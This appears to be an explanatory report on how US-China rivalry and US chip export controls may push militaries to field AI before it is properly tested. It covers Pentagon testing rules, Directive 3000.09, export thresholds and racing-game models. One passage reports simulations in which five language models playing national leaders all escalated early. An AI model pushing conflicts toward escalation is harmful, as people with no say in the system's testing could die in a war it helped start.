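# US-China rivalry, export controls and the pressure to field military AI before it is tested

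## The claim, and how military AI is tested and fielded

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, in uses that run from office chatbots and the sorting of intelligence to target recognition and weapons that pick their own targets. Since 2022 the United States has also used export controls, rules that require a government licence to send listed goods abroad, to limit China's access to the most powerful AI chips. Some researchers and officials argue that this competition pushes both militaries to put AI systems into the hands of operational units before anyone has properly found out what the systems do and where they fail. That is a claim about cause and effect, and it has four links, each of which can hold or break without the others:

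- Rivalry creates urgency. Officials hurry because they fear the other side will get ahead, and would hurry less without that fear.
- Urgency shortens evaluation. The hurry cuts into testing and review, and not only into contracting or paperwork.
- Shorter evaluation produces worse systems. Units receive systems with dangerous faults that fuller testing would have caught.
- Export controls change the urgency. They might ease it by securing an American lead, or sharpen it by convincing China that it must catch up at any price.

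American officials cite rivals when they call for speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders security agencies to adopt AI faster and says that competitors use autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

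Officials' stated reason may not be their actual motive, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* places the June memorandum in a wider agenda of faster AI development, lighter oversight and dominance over China. An administration that wanted faster development and lighter oversight might have written much the same orders even without a rival.

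### From the developer's tests to the unit

American weapons normally go through developmental testing first, in which contractors and government engineers try out the design and correct its faults before production. The government then runs operational tests, with typical users in realistic conditions, to learn whether the system is effective and suitable before full-rate production. Weapons also go through live-fire tests of their survivability and lethality. These definitions come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own testers. An under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing.

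Software also needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. To grant one, an official responsible for that network must judge the software's cybersecurity risk acceptable. Federal information-security law requires agencies to protect their systems, and the Pentagon's own policy sets most of the procedure. For example, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that have passed a formal cybersecurity approval. An authorization means that an official has judged a program safe to connect, but it gives a commander very little evidence of whether the program can perform a task such as recognizing a tank.

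The acquisition official in charge can halt a system by refusing to move it into production, and the network official can halt it by refusing to sign. DOT&E's power is narrower. By statute its director must approve the operational test plans of major programmes, so he can hold up a test he thinks inadequate, but he cannot veto fielding. Federal law has long barred a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported the results to the Secretary and to Congress. The law therefore requires a test and a report but not a passing result, and troops may already be using the first units produced.

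Much of the rest is policy, which a Secretary of Defense can rewrite, including the detailed instructions on test strategies and on what counts as adequate testing. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth told DOT&E to drop every function that statute did not require and to cut civilian staff.

A Secretary can also leave the tests in place and shift the burden of proof. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems which, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. It also tells approvers to grant interim permission where testing points to low or manageable risk. (Hegseth later issued a corrected version, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported, so details may have changed.)

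Who tests a military AI system matters, as does how much it is tested. Hegseth's Project Agincourt, a plan of 30 September 2026 for a new autonomous warfare command, gives a prominent role to a joint task force. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists that task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the task force handles both testing and deployment, the people who judge whether a system is ready will belong to the organization that wants to use it.

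### The middle tier

Congress created the "middle tier" of acquisition in the defence authorization act for 2016, for systems that a service can prototype or field within about five years. Programmes on this pathway skip the ordinary joint process for setting requirements and many of the reviews and documents required of major programmes. They have also fallen outside the legal definition of a major programme, even when they cost as much as one, so the ban on full production before operational testing does not automatically apply to them. DOT&E can still place such a programme under its oversight.

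Departmental policy still calls for a test strategy in the middle tier, but the middle tier removes much of the legal protection against a decision to test less.

The case for such a pathway is that major programmes are slow. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 of them were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Programmes often blame testing for delays, but GAO put more of the blame on optimistic plans whose flaws testing exposes. It also found that the rules for major and middle-tier programmes, which take most of the money, largely lacked the practices that leading companies use to go faster, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The rules for software and urgent needs were somewhat better. The length of a pathway therefore does not determine how well a system is tested or how early its problems are found.

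### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets further rules for weapons with autonomous functions and classifies them by whether an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

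An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree to it, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the policy chief and the Vice Chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. At that second review they have to verify, among other things, that:

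- tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it;
- trained operators can readily understand its controls;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct behaviour nobody intended;
- lawyers have completed their review.

The directive's exemptions are wide. It requires no senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, or for non-lethal systems that use non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system, so an AI tool that only advises a human planner can influence a strike without falling under the directive. The directive also does not ban any class of weapon. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*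 (2023) reported experts making that point when the directive came out.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the approvals, and a separate section requires rigorous developmental and operational testing whatever the acquisition pathway. As the directive is written, then, a middle-tier prototype or a fighter aircraft must still be tested even if its review is waived. But the directive is department policy, and the department can change it.

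The Pentagon may already have changed the 2023 text. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and searches up to early December have found no published replacement. The lack of one doesn't show that the 2023 text remains in force as written, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine this year without telling the public.

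### Why AI is harder to test than a missile

A missile obeys known physics, so testers who fire it at 10 and 20 kilometres can predict a good deal about how it will perform at 15. They can predict much less about how a neural network will behave between the conditions they have tested, because it learns statistical patterns from its training data, including unintended ones. A model that finds tanks in summer may miss them in snow or through a different camera.

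Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials, even when conditions stay fixed. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, testers need about 300 independent trials in a row without a failure, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of passing them all. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

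Developers also retrain models often, and a new version that is better at spotting artillery may be worse at telling ambulances from trucks. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. Directive 3000.09 addresses this by requiring further tests, after the initial operational ones, to confirm that changes have not degraded critical safety features. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is meant to keep suppliers from gaining leverage over the military, but it also helps testers a little, perhaps unintentionally, because they need to know which version they have.

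The other difficulty is that operators tend to stop checking an automated aid that is usually right. A language model makes this worse because its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Testing the model alone misses this problem, so testers have to observe a tired analyst using it. According to GAO, DOT&E's 2023 plan acknowledged that the office needed updated guidance for testing AI-enabled systems.

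### One model on the path

A model that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video would resemble part of Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project since 2017. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described Maven as detecting and identifying objects in imagery. Suppose the model catches 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for launchers (the numbers are invented).

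The developer tries the model on 500 launchers and 500 trucks. It raises 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are right. Government engineers then vary the weather, altitude and camouflage, and a network official checks its security. Next, operational testers fly it over a region with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. It raises about 48 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so two in three alarms are wrong, though the model has not changed. The consequences depend on whether analysts check each alarm or accept it unchecked, and only a realistic test with real analysts will show which they do.

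An AI model used by analysts is not a weapon system, so the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidance applies to it instead of Directive 3000.09. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that the department reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026, so the guidance's effect depends heavily on how seriously each service and agency takes that job.

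Suppose the service later loads a smaller version onto an armed drone. If an operator selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, so it must undergo the directive's testing but needs no senior review. If the drone may select launchers for itself, it needs both approvals. A change in what the drone is permitted to do can therefore change how much evaluation it needs, even if the hardware stays the same. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American firm Anduril, whose technical abilities could plausibly qualify them as autonomous. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage.

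### What counts as rushed

A system is rushed if a military fields it with less evaluation than the service's own rules or its own testers called for. A drone that reaches units in eight months is not rushed if it went through every test its testers asked for. Skipping the operational test makes a drone rushed even if it took nine years to field. A system fielded under a lawful waiver can also be rushed, because the waiver removes a requirement that the rules would otherwise have imposed. Granting the waiver can still be the right decision if troops would die waiting for the system.

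The definition has a weakness, because a service can lower its requirements and then meet them. Testers' objections will reveal some of these cases. Identifying the others means examining how the rules changed and whether urgency caused the change. This work requires documents such as test plans, waivers and testers' reports, many of which militaries keep secret.

### Three uses of computing power

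Chip controls affect military AI by limiting compute, the processing power that AI needs, and they affect some uses much more than others. Training a large general-purpose model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months, so a country that cannot buy or make such chips in quantity is held back most in this kind of training. The launcher-finder is a much smaller model that a laboratory could train on a modest number of chips.

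Running large models in data centres also takes advanced chips, but the number needed grows with use. Chips that are too weak or too few to train a leading model may be enough to run one. A military short of advanced chips might still run a capable model for fewer people, run it more slowly, or use a smaller one.

Weight and battery limit the computing power a drone can carry. A leading data-centre chip can draw 700 watts or more, which a small quadcopter cannot spare, so the drone carries a low-power processor closer to those in commercial electronics. Such a processor can be enough for an attack drone. According to Just Security, the quadcopters that attacked Russian airfields in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal and identify targets with onboard computer vision, although operators had chosen the final target groups. Controls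 on data-centre chips could therefore set back a Chinese planning system built on a large language model while barely affecting a Chinese attack drone.

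## What the export controls restrict, 2022 to 2026

To send an advanced AI chip to China, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS lists controlled goods under codes: 3A090 for the chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and others for chipmaking tools. The rules for each code specify which destinations require a licence and how officials should treat applications. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and have no default answer under "case-by-case review".

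BIS can also impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. In April 2026 it used such letters to restrict supplies to Hua Hong, a Chinese chipmaker. Hua Hong reportedly stands to take over some production of AI chips for Huawei, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026).

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, designs them in California and buys them from a manufacturer in Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods leaving American ports wouldn't cover most of them. BIS therefore claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or tools, as practically all advanced chips do. It can also use this claimed authority to stop Taiwanese factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery outside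 China. As Tolomia (2026) reported for the business site Quartz, BIS restated on 31 May 2026 that a firm with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence wherever it operates outside the United States.

### Why civilian buyers need a licence too

The rules cover the whole of China because a narrower ban would be easy to evade. A server that trains a shopping assistant can also train a model for planning air strikes, and the seller can't see what the buyer does with it after delivery. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also encourages private firms and universities to share technology with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. If only military buyers needed a licence, the PLA could buy servers through a university or use a model that a private firm had trained.

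BIS has given military reasons from the start. In October 2022 it said that China was using advanced chips to improve autonomous military systems and the speed and accuracy of military decision-making, planning and logistics. It repeated the point about autonomous systems in its May 2025 guidance, quoted in the trade journal WorldECR (2025). The controls have always had wider aims too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a policy, going back to 2018, of limiting China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips and its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them.

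### The thresholds, and the chips Nvidia built to fit under them

BIS decides whether a chip is "advanced" mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so without multiplying by bit length, a chip would seem twice as powerful when it switched from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. BIS uses the chip's highest result across all bit lengths and leaves out the extra speed manufacturers advertise for skipping zeros.

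Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip when it came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* summarizes the October 2022 rule, which covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored 4,800 or more on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because chips that train a large model together must constantly pass results to one another. The A100 met both conditions, with a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

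Nvidia responded by making two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in TPP but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese firms could buy them freely for about a year.

BIS dropped the connection test in its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that "performance density" replaced it. This is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it catches small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine into a large one. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections. A lower band started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. BIS described its targets as chips "critical for military advantage".

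Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the lower band. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Under the October 2023 rule? |
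|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

TPP does not measure memory performance, which is the H20's strength. The chip has 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, but it reads from its memory about a fifth faster. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new word, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can run. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

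The low-power processors on small drones fall well below the thresholds. A processor that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 800.

### Memory and chipmaking tools, December 2024

By late 2024 Huawei and other Chinese firms were designing their own AI chips, and BIS moved to restrict the parts and machines they needed. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of their area. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves roughly 7.

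The same package added controls on two dozen kinds of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organizations on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence even for many ordinary goods. BIS gave the military reason in the title of its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors for Military Applications* (2024). The text refers to both AI and the next generation of advanced weapon systems.

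A limit on memory takes effect more slowly than a limit on finished chips, because Chinese firms could use stocks they had already bought. It also has a wider effect, because it limits production of chips that no American company designed.

### Rules made and unmade, 2025 and 2026

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025 and divided countries into three groups, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. Eighteen allies could buy without limit. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could raise by making security commitments to Washington. The rule also controlled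 the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China stayed in place. BIS also warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could raise a "red flag" for uses in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges a seller to ask questions, but the warning did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

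In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, because buyers might put the chip into a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company said the government had assured it that licences would follow, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Officials defended the reversal by arguing that it was better to keep China dependent on American technology, and did not claim that the chip had become less useful to the PLA.

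President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 by saying that Nvidia could sell China the H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), dated 13 January, put the decision into effect for the H200, AMD's rival MI325X and similar chips. The rule itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption that applications to export these chips would be denied with case-by-case review. The chips still need a licence. Among other conditions, a US laboratory must test them, and exports of a chip model to China may not exceed half of its American sales.

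In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. Direct H200 purchases do not seem to have become a main source of supply later in the year either. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a report of 9 November, Downing (2026) identified two ways for Chinese customers to get Nvidia's computing power, renting chips abroad and buying cards that comply with the rules, and found that both were in short supply.

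### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Renting had become so important because the rules restricted the shipment of chips. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy an H100, but it could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its software on one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as this business grew. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) traces the opening for Chinese firms abroad to the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

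BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a presidential order now requires. BIS argues that rented computing power can be used to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

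Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to about 750, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* rounds it to roughly 760. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster among several buildings.

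A cluster just below the threshold would be too small to train a leading general-purpose model in a reasonable time, but more than large enough to train a small one, such as the launcher-finding model. Older prohibitions on military-intelligence uses can still apply below the threshold.

Data centres must now check who owns their customers, and exporters must keep records of those checks and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign to resolve before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The requirement also applies after delivery. If an operator in Thailand installs the chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, it needs permission for the change. The rules rarely try to separate harmless Chinese uses from dangerous ones, but BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such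 as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which falls under a separate requirement with an exception for approved entities.

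The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, the date BIS gives for its publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule's text makes it effective on publication. Accounts differ on the date. The press release, BIS (2026), is dated 15 November, and most reports use 16 November, when the government put the text on public display. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says it never enforced.

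The legal basis is less settled. BIS maintains that chips supplied for a Chinese company's remote use have needed a licence since 2023, which would mean some existing rental arrangements were unlawful all along. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one. An operator denied a licence will probably raise both points in court.

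### Smuggling, the Megaspeed case and Congress

Chips are small and valuable, which makes them easy to smuggle. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. WorldECR reported that Singapore had charged three men with fraud after being drawn into an American investigation of whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had evaded the controls. By November 2026, according to Downing, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. High prices show that the controls make chips scarce, but they also give people more reason to smuggle them.

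Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres and buys large numbers of Nvidia chips, has become the best-known case. American officials have been investigating since at least 2025 whether it helped Chinese firms get round the rules. Nvidia said that year that its own checks had found no sign of diverted chips. The Vanguard USA, relying on the technology site TechCrunch, reports that the government wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. It also reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned days before the November rule amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to the company. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week after the rule came out, under pressure from Trump and with the allegations unresolved.

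BIS has to enforce a rule it did not write, which could affect whether the rule works. Its press release attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule. ChinaTalk supports the rule and thinks it could constrain China significantly, but regards enforcement as an open question. It estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. That figure is uncertain, because ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April, before it rebuilt its model.

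Private companies and other governments help enforce the controls. Downing reports that Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Congress has considered several bills to tighten the controls. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had backed, in January 2026, but it had not become law when the November rule came out. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block large arms sales. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

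### China's counter-measures

China has answered with export controls, chiefly on minerals whose supply it dominates. A day after the December 2024 package, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. In April 2025, responding more to American tariffs than to chip rules, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft.

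The most direct exchange of export controls came in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls. It would refuse licences for foreign military users and review case by case any sales for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, BIS suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for a year. China's April licensing rules stayed in force, giving Beijing leverage over American weapons production, somewhat like the leverage Washington has over Chinese computing.

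Beijing has also told Chinese companies not to buy chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then pressed firms to avoid it. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. In January 2026, as BIS published the H200 rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 was not permitted. One likely motive is to guarantee Huawei and other domestic chipmakers a market. Beijing's pressure also makes the effect of the American controls harder to measure, because either could reduce China's purchases of Nvidia chips.

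China's Commerce Ministry warned of new counter-measures on 17 November 2026, two days before the rule on foreign data centres took effect, as EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The position in early December 2026

In early December 2026 a Chinese company still needs a licence for an H100, an H200 or anything stronger, though BIS will consider the H200 case by case. When a Chinese firm rents large amounts of computing power abroad, the supplier or the data centre now needs a licence. ChinaTalk notes that this rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could rent chips there, but ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

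The rule may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Shipments already on their way when it took effect have until 19 December to arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and it has not said what would count for or against them.

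## The case that racing makes careful evaluation less likely

Export controls can change how carefully militaries test AI only if competition affects testing. Some researchers think it does, through "racing dynamics", in which each side takes more risk than it would choose alone because it fears the other will get ahead. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or misinformed.

Evaluation takes time. GAO found that over-optimistic plans cause more delay than testing does, but the argument requires only that a service that tests properly will sometimes hold back a system it could have fielded.

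Delay matters more when a rival is close. If the United States led China by five years in some kind of military AI, another six months of testing would use up little of that lead, but the same tests could use up all of a six-month lead.

When a military AI system fails, some of the harm falls on people who had no say in how it was tested, such as the passengers of a bus that a drone mistakes for a missile launcher. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, gives accidental escalation of a crisis as an example of a risk that rival states share. Language models might cause such an escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations from 2024 in which five models played the leaders of imaginary nations, and all five escalated early on. Officers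 might ignore a model's advice to escalate, but if they followed it into a war, both countries would suffer.

Each side therefore tests less than both would prefer. If a military spends another month on tests, it bears all the disadvantage of the delay, but some of the harm that the tests prevent would have fallen on others. It might accept the delay if its rival also delayed, but it can't count on that.

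### The leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning as a game in which teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. The game fits weapons less well.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down by the same amount, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is:

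- 1 if it wins and its AI works;
- 1 − e if the other team wins and that team's AI works;
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. (Armstrong and colleagues write this gap as Δ.) If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can stay behind and expect s × (1 − e). Or it can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is also its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

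s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. At e = 0.5 it can choose s = 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40 per cent. The follower then has no reason to overtake, because its expected payoff is 0.3 whether it stays behind (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.6 − 0.3). A larger lead also lowers the risk, and with D = 0.5 and e = 0.5 the leader can be completely safe.

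When e is 0.5 and D is 0.3, racing leaves both teams worse off than an agreement on complete safety. Under the agreement, the leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.6, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the follower could then break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.7, and win with an expected payoff of almost 0.7. The agreement therefore needs enforcement. At e = 1 the follower has no reason to sign, since it gets 0 whether it loses to a safe leader or suffers a disaster.

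Export controls could move both numbers, because they might widen the American lead and might also deepen the enmity.

The formula suggests that a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is short or when it strongly fears losing. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured D or e for two militaries, and the game puts capability and safety on the same scale only for convenience.

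### More teams and more information

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability decides most races and cutting corners gains little. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
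| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

More surprisingly, information also tends to make the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is just behind can tell that a small difference will decide the race, so it has more reason to cut corners than a team that knows nothing. This result also has exceptions. With µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams that know everything face a 67 per cent risk, against 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability.

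American and Chinese intelligence services learn something about each other's military AI, so the realistic choice is between better and worse estimates, not complete ignorance. The basic game does not show which is safer in general.

### Luck, secrecy and two sides that both field

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the game more realistic by adding luck. A higher score now improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. How much it helps depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

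chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level. A state whose k is higher by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5, and 73 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher k becomes certain to win, and the game approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to skip precautions if doing so barely improves its chances of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information reduces risk. States that learn about each other may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, shared information was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6.

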